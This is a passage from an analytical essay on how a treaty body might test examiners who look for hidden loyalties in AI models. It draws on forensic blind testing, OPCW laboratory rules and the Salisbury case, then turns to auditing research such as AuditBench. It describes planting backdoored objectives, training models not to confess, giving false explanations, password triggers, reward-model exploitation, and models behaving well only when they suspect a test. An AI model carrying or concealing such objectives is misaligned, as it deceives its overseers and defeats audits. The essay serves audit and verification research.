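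Houston's analysts made no errors in the blood, fingerprint or firearms tests, though there were only 25 firearms cases. Even after 189 blood tests, the laboratory's director could say with 95% confidence only that the error rate was below 3% for samples containing alcohol and below 9% for samples without it. The second limit was higher because there had been fewer samples without alcohol. A treaty body that tested its examiners on few clean models would be similarly unsure how often they make false accusations.

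In one fake case, an analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine in a sample that the quality staff believed contained only cocaine. Further testing showed that the analyst was right, and the staff had probably contaminated the sample themselves. A test model could easily have unintended behaviours too, since training it in one behaviour can produce others. The organiser would have to check whether an unexpected finding was true before marking it as a false positive.

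According to the article, the programme needed no substantial budget increase, but smaller laboratories without a dedicated quality division would find it harder to copy. The programme also depends on the cooperation of the police, who lend names and case numbers, and of the county sheriff, who lets the laboratory put five false fingerprint records at a time into a regional database. Houston has not managed to arrange anything similar with the state and national DNA databases.

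### What a fake case would take for a model

Of the items Houston uses in its blind tests, a mobile phone is the closest parallel to a test model. To test the digital forensics section, the quality staff buy a cheap phone and ask a network of contacts to call and text it over time, so that it has a plausible history. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* describes these tests as costly and demanding, and the staff have turned to pawnshops to save money.

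A commercial language model has a much longer history than a phone. The examiner in the dispute between State A and State B would expect a model of commercial size, earlier versions of it, training records, a company that sells it and customers who have used it. An organiser could save money by planting an objective in a public model, but an examiner might recognise the original, download it and compare the weights to find exactly which ones the organiser had changed. The 56 models that Sheshadri and colleagues released are also public, so any examiner could have practised on them.

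A more convincing test would use a real company's unreleased model. The company would have to let outsiders retrain the model and then pretend to be under suspicion. A government would also have to file a false complaint, and diplomats on both sides would have to keep the test secret. By comparison, Houston's volunteers only lend their names to paperwork that nobody outside the laboratory will read. A treaty organisation seems unlikely to approve a fake accusation between governments, which could leak, move markets or provoke retaliation.

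Even perfectly disguised tests would be of limited use if there were few cases. Houston's 5% target would mean 30 hidden tests a year if it were applied to the IAEA's 600 annual environmental samples, but a treaty body that handled four disputes a year would run only one hidden test every five years. Half of the body's cases could be fake as long as examiners couldn't tell which, but it would then need four false complaints a year.

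Models have one advantage over guns and blood as test material, because anyone with the weights can make an exact copy. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* quotes researchers from a fingerprint study by the FBI's laboratory, who thought hidden tests across many laboratories would be "complex to the point of infeasibility" for physical evidence, as opposed to electronic samples. A treaty body could send copies of one expensive test model to every examiner it uses. It could use that model only once, though, much as Houston can use each volunteer's fingerprints only once per examiner.

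### Hiding test models inside a real examination

A cheaper option is to tell examiners that some of the models are tests, but not which ones. Chemists already work this way on real cases. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, an OPCW laboratory receives an authentic sample as three unmarked containers, which hold the sample, a control and a blank. In the proficiency tests of the time, the sample and blank were labelled, and Livermore wrote a practice report to try out the more realistic format.

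In the dispute over State B's model, the organiser could give the examiner four models under code names:

- the disputed model;
- a copy of it that the organiser has also trained to favour State D over fishing rights;
- a clean model of similar size from another source;
- a copy of that clean model with a planted loyalty.

The examiner would report on all four models before the organiser revealed the codes. If the examiner missed the loyalty to State D, a report of "nothing found" on the disputed model would be weak evidence, because the same tools had failed on a nearly identical model. If the examiner accused the clean model, State B could fairly question any accusation against its own model.

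The clean model cannot be a copy of the disputed model, because a copy would inherit any loyalty already in it. An earlier version might work if everyone accepted that it was clean. The organiser would also have to stop the examiner from comparing the weights of the paired models, because the comparison would reveal that one had received extra training. Giving each model to a separate team would solve this but would require four teams. State B might object that the organiser could plant evidence in the disputed model. To guard against this, both sides could record a cryptographic hash of the weights before any training began. The hash is a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one number in the weights.

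Removing the labels is harder for models than for swipes. Houston's blood analysts receive little more than a tube with a barcode, but its DNA analysts may need the case report to know which part of a shirt to test. An examiner of model internals also needs some context, because there are no activations to study until somebody chooses the prompts. The organiser could give the examiner one list of suspicions to check in all four models, with State A's real complaint among several invented ones. The examiner might still recognise the disputed model by its style or because it states its developer's name. Mixing in test models is therefore a better check on skill than on honesty, since a dishonest examiner who recognised the disputed model could slant that report alone.

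Undeclared tests would be much easier under a treaty that required routine examinations. IAEA inspectors take swipe samples whether or not anyone has complained, so the agency has a steady flow of samples in which to hide its tests. If examiners checked every large model before its release, a test model could be submitted as an ordinary product awaiting approval, and no government would have to invent an accusation to get it examined.

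## What does agreement between two laboratories prove?

Even a laboratory with excellent grades will sometimes be wrong about a real sample, and a treaty body can't know in advance which sample that will be. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore requires any sample that leaves the inspected site for analysis to go to at least two designated laboratories. This inspection rule is in paragraph 57 of Part II of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces.

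The neighbouring paragraphs, 54 to 58, set out who controls the sample. The inspected state may keep a portion of every sample or take a duplicate, and may watch any analysis on site. Inspectors send samples off site only if they think it necessary. The Director-General selects the laboratories and is responsible for the samples' security and confidentiality. OPCW staff compile the results, and their final report must describe the laboratories' equipment and methods in detail. According to the OPCW, inspectors divide a sample into eight portions. They give one to the inspected state, use two on site and keep five in case other laboratories need them.

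Paragraph 56 also requires the Director-General to oversee the standardisation of equipment and procedures across the laboratories. Standard procedures make two reports easier to compare, but they can also lead both laboratories to miss the same things. Chemists can probably tolerate this because they know their methods well. It would be a more serious problem for examiners of AI models, because a second report is less useful the more often both examiners make the same mistake.

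### How much a second report adds

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that governments have complained about 2,000 models and that 5% of those models carry the banned loyalty. That makes 100 loyal models and 1,900 clean ones. A laboratory that detects 90% of the loyal models and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones will flag 90 loyal models and 190 clean ones, so only 90 of the 280 flagged models, or 32%, are loyal. A diplomat who had heard that the laboratory was "90% accurate" would probably trust it far too much.

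Suppose a second laboratory with the same error rates examines the 280 accused models. If its errors are independent of the first laboratory's, it will accuse 81 of the 90 loyal models and 19 of the 190 clean ones, and 81% of the joint accusations will be right. If it instead repeats half of the first laboratory's false accusations, while its detections are still independent, it will accuse 95 of the 190 clean models, and only 46% of the joint accusations will be right.

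| Who accuses the model | Loyal models accused | Clean models accused | Share of accusations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory | 90 | 190 | 90 / 280 = 32% |
| Both, with independent errors | 81 | 19 | 81 / 100 = 81% |
| Both, with half of the false accusations repeated | 81 | 95 | 81 / 176 = 46% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. Before any examination, the odds that a model is loyal are 100 to 1,900, or 1 to 19. An accusation is nine times as likely for a loyal model as for a clean one (0.9 / 0.1), so it raises the odds to 9 to 19. A second, independent accusation multiplies them by nine again, to 81 to 19. If the second laboratory repeats half of the first one's false accusations, its accusation multiplies the odds by only 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. Nobody could detect this from the second laboratory's record alone, because that laboratory could still accuse 10% of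 clean models overall.

The result also depends heavily on what share of the suspected models are loyal. If half were, because governments complained only when they had good evidence, a single accusation would be right 90% of the time. Two agreeing accusations would be right 99% of the time if the laboratories' errors were independent, and 94% if the second laboratory repeated half of the first's errors. A treaty body therefore needs some estimate of how often complaints are justified, which it would not have in its first years.

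Requiring two accusations also means State A catches only 81 of the 100 loyal models, whereas one laboratory would have caught 90.

### How two laboratories could make the same mistake

Training a dictionary of features for a commercial model is expensive, so two laboratories might well use the same one, perhaps supplied by the company under suspicion. Someone has to label each feature, usually by looking at the texts on which it is most active. If that person labelled a feature "deference to State B" when it was active on any text about diplomacy, both laboratories would find it active in the border briefings and report a loyalty to State B. Their agreement would not be independent confirmation, because both would be relying on the same person's label.

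Two laboratories might also use the same AI assistant to suggest hypotheses, write prompts and summarise thousands of the model's answers. If the assistant tended to report political bias wherever a prompt mentioned a border, it would mislead both. Two laboratories that trained activation oracles by the same recipe might likewise get the same wrong answers.

Both laboratories would probably also read State A's complaint before they started. They would begin with briefings about the border talks, and each might keep looking there until it found something. Sharing that suspicion could also make them miss the same problems, since neither would think to test the model on fishing rights.

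Even laboratories that share no tools and never communicate can make the same mistakes, because some clean models look as if they have a loyalty. Suppose that one clean model in five has a harmless slant from its training text, and that each laboratory accuses half of these models and no other clean ones. Each laboratory then wrongly accuses 10% of clean models, as before. But both laboratories accuse a quarter of the 380 slanted models among the 1,900 clean ones, which is 95. This is the same number as when the second laboratory repeated half of the first one's errors, so a joint accusation is again right only 46% of the time. Using different tools would help only if some of them could distinguish a slant from a loyalty.

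Finally, both laboratories examine the same weights. If State B's company handed over a cleaned-up copy of its model, two excellent laboratories could correctly clear the copy and still be wrong about the product. Inspectors would need to check that the copy gave the same answers as the model State A's ministries use.

### What independent confirmation would require

The treaty organisation could choose the two laboratories for their differences. The OPCW already requires two different techniques within each laboratory, and a body for AI could add that the two laboratories may not rely on the same dictionary, oracle or assistant for their findings. One laboratory might then have to use a worse tool, but that could be worthwhile. Suppose the second laboratory detected only 70% of loyal models and wrongly accused 15% of clean ones, but made its errors independently of the first. When both laboratories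 accused a model, they would be right about 69% of the time. That is much better than the 46% when the second laboratory was more accurate but repeated half of the first one's mistakes.

Neither laboratory should see the other's results, or know who the other is, until both have submitted their reports. Hiding State A's complaint among invented ones would help here too. Otherwise, the laboratories may agree on State B only because both knew from the complaint what to look for.

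The reports should also have to agree on what the loyalty is. If one laboratory reports a loyalty to State B and the other reports one to the company's chief executive, both have accused the model, but they haven't confirmed each other's findings. Requiring a match makes accidental agreement much less likely. If false accusations were spread evenly and independently over ten possible beneficiaries, only about two of the 19 joint false accusations in the example would match, and a matching pair would be right about 98% of the time. Agreement between chemists is so convincing partly because two laboratories that don't know what to expect are unlikely to name the same wrong molecule out of thousands.

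The organiser can measure how much two laboratories' errors overlap by giving both the same clean test models. If each wrongly accuses 10 out of 100, both would accuse about one of the same models if their errors were independent, and about five if half the errors were repeated, as in the example. Distinguishing these rates reliably takes many test models. Counting how often the laboratories agree is a poor substitute, because overlapping errors raise the agreement rate while making joint accusations less trustworthy. In the example, the independent laboratories agree on 82% of all models, and the ones with overlapping errors agree on 90%.

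### What to do when they disagree

If their errors are independent, the two laboratories in the example both accuse 100 models and disagree about 360. Eighteen of those 360 are loyal, which is 5%, the same share as before any examination, because one accusation and one clearance cancel out exactly at these error rates.

If two laboratories disagree and a third also accuses the model, the chance that the accusation is right rises only to 32%. A two-to-one vote is therefore no stronger evidence than one laboratory's accusation on its own, and a treaty body that treated it as confirmation would often punish an innocent state.

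It would be more useful to find out why the laboratories disagreed. Each could run the other's prompts and tools on its own copy of the weights, which is easier than in chemistry because examining a model doesn't use it up. Suppose the first laboratory found that a particular phrase makes the model write insecure code for State A's contractors, and the second had never tried that phrase. If the second laboratory tried it and got the same result, its earlier "nothing found" would be very weak evidence against the first laboratory's finding, although the two might still disagree about whether a loyalty explained the behavior.

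A harder case arises when both laboratories see the same activations but interpret them differently. The laboratory alleging a loyalty could then predict, in writing, how weakening the representation it identified would affect the model's answers, and the other laboratory could run the experiment. If the prediction failed, the treaty body should report that the question was unresolved.

Part II of the Verification Annex has no specific rule for laboratories that disagree, but it has rules for uncertainties in inspection reports. The Director-General must ask the inspected state to clarify them and must inform the Executive Council, made up of member governments, of any that remain. Inspectors may also attach differing observations to the report. A treaty body for AI could reasonably copy these rules, since they keep laboratories from deciding by vote when their evidence is inconclusive.

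### The Salisbury control sample

The OPCW's laboratories agreed with each other after a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, England, on 4 March 2018, but the result was still disputed. The attack injured Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer. Skripal was a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and then asked the OPCW to identify the chemical. The OPCW's visit was technical assistance rather than an inspection, but it still used two laboratories for each kind of sample.

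The OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at Its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) describes the procedure. OPCW experts took blood from the three victims and collected samples from places where two of them had reportedly been exposed. They divided the samples in front of a British expert and gave Britain a portion of each. Two designated laboratories received the environmental samples, and two others received the blood. The OPCW did not tell member states which laboratories it had chosen.

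On 12 April the OPCW announced that the results confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. The OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018) adds that the chemical was of high purity, but gives its name only in a classified report available to member states. The summary also says that Britain had told the OPCW team which chemical it had found. A shared expectation like this could bias an examiner of model internals quite badly, but it matters less in chemistry because of the two-technique rule.

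Two days later Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said he had confidential results from one of the laboratories, the Swiss government's at Spiez. DW reported his claim that Spiez had found BZ, an incapacitating agent, and a precursor (an ingredient for making it). Lavrov said that Western armies had held BZ and that neither the Soviet Union nor Russia had developed it. He acknowledged that Spiez had also found A-234, a nerve agent of the Novichok family, but called its presence strange because it evaporates easily and so much time had passed before the sampling. TASS's *Russia asks OPCW why Swiss experts’ conclusions on Salisbury case omitted* reports that he asked why the OPCW had left the BZ finding out of its report, and argued that the victims' symptoms fitted BZ better than A-234.

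The Director-General replied at an Executive Council meeting on 18 April. He said in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) that the OPCW's own laboratory had put 3Q, a BZ precursor, into a control sample as part of its normal quality checks. Two designated laboratories had correctly reported it, and the OPCW's report included the finding. He said the precursor had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury, and that the laboratories had identified only the nerve agent in them.

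Russia's foreign ministry said this explanation did not match its own analysis of the OPCW's report, and demanded "all available data", according to The Moscow Times (2018). At the Council meeting, Russia's ambassador argued instead that the OPCW had not shown that the chemical came from Russia, and that other countries had worked on such agents (Shulgin, 2018, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*). He did not mention BZ or Spiez. He said Russia would accept no conclusions until its experts had access to the victims, the analytical data and all of Britain's information.

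The OPCW's account of the chemistry is much stronger than Russia's. It explains why a BZ precursor appeared in the laboratories' results, and even Lavrov's version included the nerve agent. But Shulgin was right that identifying a chemical does not establish who used it, and the OPCW had not claimed otherwise in its public summary. He also had a point about access. The Director-General confirmed that the OPCW does not share laboratories' full reports with member states, to protect the laboratories' identities. Russia therefore had to trust the OPCW for part of the evidence, and it had no samples of its own to test.

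Confidentiality also prevented Spiez from defending itself. Its spokesman said its contract with the OPCW barred it from confirming or denying anything, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. Switzerland's representative would not say whether Spiez had taken part, but she disputed the alleged quotation. In *Statement by Nadine Olivieri Lozano* (2018), she said that a Spiez report would not have used such language and that the confidentiality agreements exist to keep the analysis impartial. Britain's ambassador called Lavrov's remarks a breach of the treaty, PBS reported.

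Adding more laboratories has not settled disputes of this kind with Russia. When the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill in 2020, the OPCW's finding of a nerve agent matched those of laboratories in Germany, France and Sweden, but Shulgin demanded "physical evidence", according to The Moscow Times. After Navalny died in prison, laboratories in five European countries identified a frog toxin in samples from his body, and Russian officials dismissed the finding as "necro-propaganda", according to Meduza's *Scientists in five European countries confirmed that Alexey Navalny was killed* (2026). The Salisbury case also remains open at the OPCW. Russia sent another note about it in February 2026, and the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) leaves the matter to member states and the Council.

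An accused government has reasons to reject a finding no matter how many laboratories support it. Agreement between laboratories may do more to persuade undecided governments. At the April 2018 meeting, Switzerland accepted the OPCW's confirmation that someone had used a Novichok agent, but it wanted to wait for the criminal investigation before deciding who was responsible.

The Salisbury dispute shows why an organiser who hides test models in a real examination should be able to prove later what it planted in them. Suppose State B obtained a laboratory's draft report and announced that the examiners had found a loyalty to State D and suppressed it. The organiser would reply that the model was a test, but this would look like an invented excuse. Before the laboratories began, the organiser could write down what it had planted in each test model, add a long random string so that nobody could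 guess the text, and give both governments a cryptographic hash of the record. Once the reports were in, it could release the record, and either government could check that it matched the hash.

Only State B, the accused, would have its model's weights, whereas in the Salisbury case the accuser had portions of the samples and the accused had none. State A would therefore have more reason to reject a finding that the model was clean, unless the treaty let State A's own experts repeat the work at the secure site.

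## Does finding a planted objective show skill at reading model internals?

In an OPCW test, a laboratory must submit the data behind each chemical it identifies, so its grade depends on how well it used its instruments. If an examiner only had to name a model's planted objective, the grade would not necessarily depend on skill at reading the model's internals. A model with a hidden loyalty still answers questions, and an examiner who asks good ones may find the loyalty without looking at the model's activations. Experiments with automated examiners suggest that questioning the model is often easier than reading its internals.

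### What AuditBench found

Sheshadri and colleagues made the 56 models in AuditBench by planting 14 behaviours in four ways each. In one behaviour, which closely resembles State A's complaint, the model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Others include scepticism toward AI regulation and constant flattery. Half of the models learned their behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and half from invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess under questioning, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

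The investigator in these experiments was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always talk to the test model, and in most sets of runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a grading model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of test model and tool, or 896 times per tool.

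| What the investigator had besides conversation | Uses internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | No | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with a helper | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
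| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The text completion tool has the model continue raw text instead of answering a user. It succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned from documents, probably because those models tended to produce more text like those documents. Its success therefore depended partly on how the researchers had built the test.

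White-box methods, which read or alter a model's internals, had mixed results. On models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confessing, the five white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. With the stronger training against confessing, investigators with white-box tools did almost four percentage points worse than those who only talked to the model.

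White-box tools could still make a large difference on particular behaviours. On one of the models that opposed AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by conversation alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, after features related to AI governance led it to ask about AI policy. An activation oracle raised the count to 14. But two of the black-box tools raised it to 15, so reading internals was not the only good way to find the behaviour.

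### Stronger investigators and harder questions

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a better investigator might learn more from the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that careful packaging of tools may matter less as investigators become more capable. Two later experiments are relevant, though neither isolates the effect of a stronger investigator.

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave AuditBench's standard investigator a new tool, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own trained behaviours. The researchers trained hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter that got each copy to report its own. The investigator succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% with the best white-box tool. Sheshadri and colleagues report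 58.0% for text completion, so the improvement over the best earlier tool may be only one percentage point.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a stronger investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a harder question. Their test model came from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which three of four blinded human teams had found its objective. The model had been trained on invented research about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It then learned to exploit most of these flaws, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. To succeed, the investigator had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known flaws in reward models, not just list the habits.

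The investigator's new tool was a natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation into a written explanation, and a second model reconstructs the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards explanations that make the reconstruction more accurate. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), investigators with this tool and no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Without it, they won less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading internals.

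This is probably the best evidence in favour of reading internals, because the tool helped investigators connect the model's odd habits, which was the one thing conversation had not let them do. It did not help them find significantly more of those habits. State A's officials, who have already noticed soft drafts and insecure code, would also need help connecting what they have seen. But even with the tool, about six runs in seven failed, on a model with dozens of behaviours that could have revealed its objective.

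Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Sonnet 4.6 partly because it had no knowledge of the earlier paper describing the test model. A treaty body that tested automated examiners would also have to check that they had no knowledge of the answers, since a published answer can be in a model's training data.

### Good evidence and wrong conclusions

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured their tools without a full investigation. They gave each tool's outputs to Claude Haiku 4.5 in a single prompt and asked for ten guesses. They had another model judge whether at least a tenth of the outputs were strong evidence of the true behaviour. Some tools that did well in these checks did not help the investigator, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. They offer three explanations for it.

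Investigators often did not use a good tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it. When the investigator could write the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. The versions with a helper did better because the helper generated up to 100 varied prompts at once.

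Poor evidence also distracted the investigator from approaches that worked. A model steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, and the investigator spent its time pursuing the confession. Investigators that read Petri's summaries asked the test model about a third as many questions as investigators without them. Half of those that read the summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation, that other investigators almost never raised.

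Finally, recognising evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder produced relevant features, about the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Investigators also misinterpreted evidence that didn't come from internals. Petri's summaries described a model that became steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

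These failures are a good reason to test how examiners use their tools as well as the tools themselves. A treaty body could approve a sparse autoencoder because its features were relevant, and then receive reports from examiners who had followed the wrong features. Examiners also have to choose which layer to examine. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer of the same model included references to specific habits but not to the flaws in reward models that explained them. An examiner who applied an approved tool to that layer would have missed the main finding.

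However, testing the whole examiner makes the result harder to interpret. A pass means that some combination of judgement, questioning and tools worked, but the treaty body may have wanted evidence about only one of these.

### How to pass without reading an activation

If the treaty body set its pass mark at 44%, just low enough for the best white-box investigator in Shenoy and colleagues' comparison to qualify, an examiner who used text completion and ignored the internals would pass easily. Another examiner would also pass easily by asking the same policy question about Russia and several other countries and noticing which answers were softer, provided that this worked about as well on the other test models. State A's ministries could do much of this from their own offices.

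An examiner can use a model's weights without understanding them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that briefly trains 3% to 25% of a model's weights towards a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour tends to show it after less training than one that does not. The method separated seven AuditBench models from the original model without anyone interpreting activations. An introspection adapter also requires the weights, but the examiner only reads the altered model's output. Both methods could be useful in a real dispute, but success with either would not show that an examiner could read activations.

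Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this problem the elicitation confounder: a white-box tool may appear to help although the examiner could have got the same information by asking. They also give a limit on how much such a tool can help an ideal examiner, who makes perfect use of the conversation and any explanation the model gives, predict the model's next decision. The tool can raise this examiner's accuracy by at most √(*I*/2), where *I* is the information the tool carries about that decision beyond everything the examiner already has. The limit is ten percentage points if *I* is 0.02 nats (a unit of information), and zero if *I* is zero.

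Real examiners overlook things, so a tool can also raise their scores by repeating what was already in the conversation. A higher score with a tool therefore doesn't show by itself that the examiner learned anything available only from the internals.

### Taking away the conversation

The most direct remedy is to give the examiner recorded activations from a fixed set of prompts and no chance to talk to the model. But an examiner with an activation oracle might still use text inversion to reconstruct the model's answers from the activations and judge those instead.

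A test like this would also leave out much of the examiner's real work. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked it by talking to the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that white-box methods should be judged together with outputs, because anyone with access to activations could almost certainly also question the model.

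The treaty body could instead compare examiners' results with and without access to the internals. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates tools similarly, by how much better an AI predictor does with a tool than without it. But examiners could deliberately do badly without the internals to make their improvement look larger, so other people would have to provide the baseline.

The comparison would also depend on which objectives the organiser planted. Wang and colleagues audited 163 medical models that they had trained to be biased by a patient's race, gender or age. All three of their white-box tools helped the investigator identify the racial bias, but one of them, steering, lowered the investigator's average score on the age bias by 0.21 on a five-point scale. An examiner could therefore look skilled or unskilled at reading internals depending on the mix of test models.

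### Planting objectives that outputs do not reveal

An organiser could also choose test models whose words are unhelpful or misleading. Wang and colleagues found that black-box methods tended to succeed more on models that mentioned the planted bias more often in their written reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.79. The organiser could measure how often each model does this before a test and reject models that mention the bias often.

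Zhong and colleagues trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of ten listed facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false explanation based on other facts. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict the rest.

| What the investigator had besides ten decisions | Truthful explanations | No explanation trained | False explanations |
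|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| The best white-box tool | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |

Asking the model for its reason worked best when the reason was true and was slightly harmful when it was false. The best white-box tool, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the decision, was about equally useful in all three cases. A simpler tool of the same kind also helped. Sparse autoencoders and several other tools gave no reliable benefit. Some of their results depended mostly on which fact was examined, such as a car's colour, and not on whether the rule used that fact. An examiner who mistakes a model's knowledge of State B for loyalty to it would make a similar error.

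Models with false explanations would make good test material, because an examiner who relied on conversation would tend to report the wrong objective. They would also be fairly realistic, because a company that planted a loyalty would want the model to give innocent reasons for its drafts. But these models had two billion weights and very simple rules, and the white-box gains were only three to five points. A much larger model with a more complicated loyalty could easily be harder to read.

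Models that hint at a secret word, like those on which Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle, are a simpler option. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied explanation tools to such models without retraining the tools for them. According to the paper, an auditor will probably receive an altered copy like this. An explanation that only paraphrased the surrounding text would not contain the word, but a tool might still produce it by inference from the hints, so the organiser should measure how often someone with only the text can guess it.

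An objective that never affected any output would be harmless, and no treaty would need to ban it. A planted objective therefore has to affect some outputs, so the organiser can only make the behaviour rare, for example by tying it to a password, or make it a poor guide to its cause, as in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test model. The second design seems better for this purpose because the examiner can see that something is wrong and has to explain it. But the organiser must withhold training records that a real examiner would ask for, because investigators who had the relevant part of the training data often found the invented research almost immediately by searching for "reward model".

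### Requiring a causal test

The treaty body could ask examiners to prove, with a written prediction, that they had found the part of the model responsible. The organiser would test the prediction by running the experiment on prompts the examiner had not seen. The same kind of prediction could help settle a disagreement between two laboratories.

In a small example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and an explanation of its activations suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed the explanation to refer to a mouse, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. When the added difference was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

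A single failed experiment would therefore be weak evidence that the examiner had misread the model. A successful one could also mislead, because a large enough change to the activations will alter almost any model's answers. Suppose, in the running case, that weakening the alleged loyalty to State B made the border drafts more balanced. The organiser should also change the activations by the same amount in a random direction, and repeat the original change on briefs about State D. If these changes affected the drafts just as much, the examiner would have found a way to disturb the model rather than the source of its loyalty.

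This remedy tests the claim the treaty body cares about, that a particular representation affects the model's behaviour. But it is expensive and would penalise examiners for the current weakness of steering. For now, a successful prediction might earn extra credit but not be required to pass.

### Grading the internal evidence

An AI test could also mark the examiner's evidence separately from the answer. Zhong and colleagues scored both the investigator's predictions and whether it had named the facts that the hidden rule used. In models with no trained explanation, their best tool improved the predictions by 4.7 points compared with using ten decisions alone, and the score for naming the right facts by 16.8 points. The separate score showed that the investigator had learned a lot about what the model relied on, even though it couldn't always work out the exact rule.

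Graders can also undervalue evidence from model internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with a grading program from an earlier experiment and found that it gave too little credit to reports that used internals instead of training data. They added a clause to fix this, marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the program until its marks agreed with theirs. A treaty body would need to settle such rules before a test, or an examiner who failed could say that the graders preferred another method.

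Grading an explanation by how well it matches the activation would be a mistake, because an explanation can be specific to an activation and still say something untrue about it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested whether an explanation could be used to pick out its activation from a set of 40. This worked 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when one claim in the explanation was changed to something false. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also found that prolonged training can make natural language autoencoders worse at some auditing tasks.

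Graders should instead check individual claims against facts that the organiser knows. Bazzani and Mossing's tasks suggest some, such as whether a hint misled the model or whether the model silently made something up. An examiner might get credit for saying correctly that State B's identity changed a draft and State C's did not, and lose credit for inventing a password. Vague claims should earn nothing. *Distill to Detect* (2026) reports that AuditBench's public scorer already counts vague final answers, such as "the model seems biased", as failures.

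The main weakness of separate grading is that an examiner could find the objective by talking to the model and then search the activations for something that seemed to support it. The organiser could reduce this risk by making examiners submit their claims about the internals before they talk to the model, then letting them revise their conclusions afterwards. This rule should apply to only part of the test, because it would exclude ideas that examiners get from conversation and could properly confirm in the internals.

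Separate grading is probably the best of these remedies to start with, because it lets examiners work as they would on a real case. Including some models that give false explanations would make it much harder for examiners to do well just by talking to the models.

### Does the method matter if the answer is right?

A treaty organisation might reply that it wants to know whether State B's model has a secret loyalty, and doesn't care how the examiner finds out. This is a strong argument. In AuditBench, a rule favouring white-box methods would have led examiners to miss behaviours they could have found by asking the model. Evidence from conversation is also easier to share. If an examiner discovers that a certain phrase makes the model write insecure code, State A can check this by typing the phrase into its own copy of the product, but it would have to trust the examiner about a finding based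 on activations.

The reply fails if the model behaves differently during an examination. Anthropic reports that in 16% of cases in one coding evaluation, its autoencoder's explanations contained signs that Claude suspected a test, although Claude never said so. The figure was below 1% for real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. These figures depend on a tool that sometimes invents details, and a model can suspect a test without hiding a loyalty. But a model that could recognise an examiner might write fair border briefings only while it was being examined. An examiner could also miss a loyalty that depends on a password the examiner never tries. Reading internals might not expose that loyalty either, but an examiner who relies on conversation would have no other method.

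It also fails when both governments agree about what the model does but disagree about why. State B could accept every example of a soft draft and still insist that the drafts and the faulty code were unrelated defects. More conversation would only produce more examples of both, whereas a steering experiment could test for a common cause. A test that rewarded only finding odd behaviour would give no evidence that the examiner could run such an experiment.

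Finally, access to the weights is a large concession for State B, since they are the company's most valuable property and a leak would be irreversible. If the examiner will only question the model, the treaty could require the company to provide a supervised chat connection without giving access to the weights. State B could reasonably demand evidence that examiners who ask for the weights know how to use them.

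## Do planted objectives resemble objectives that arise on their own?

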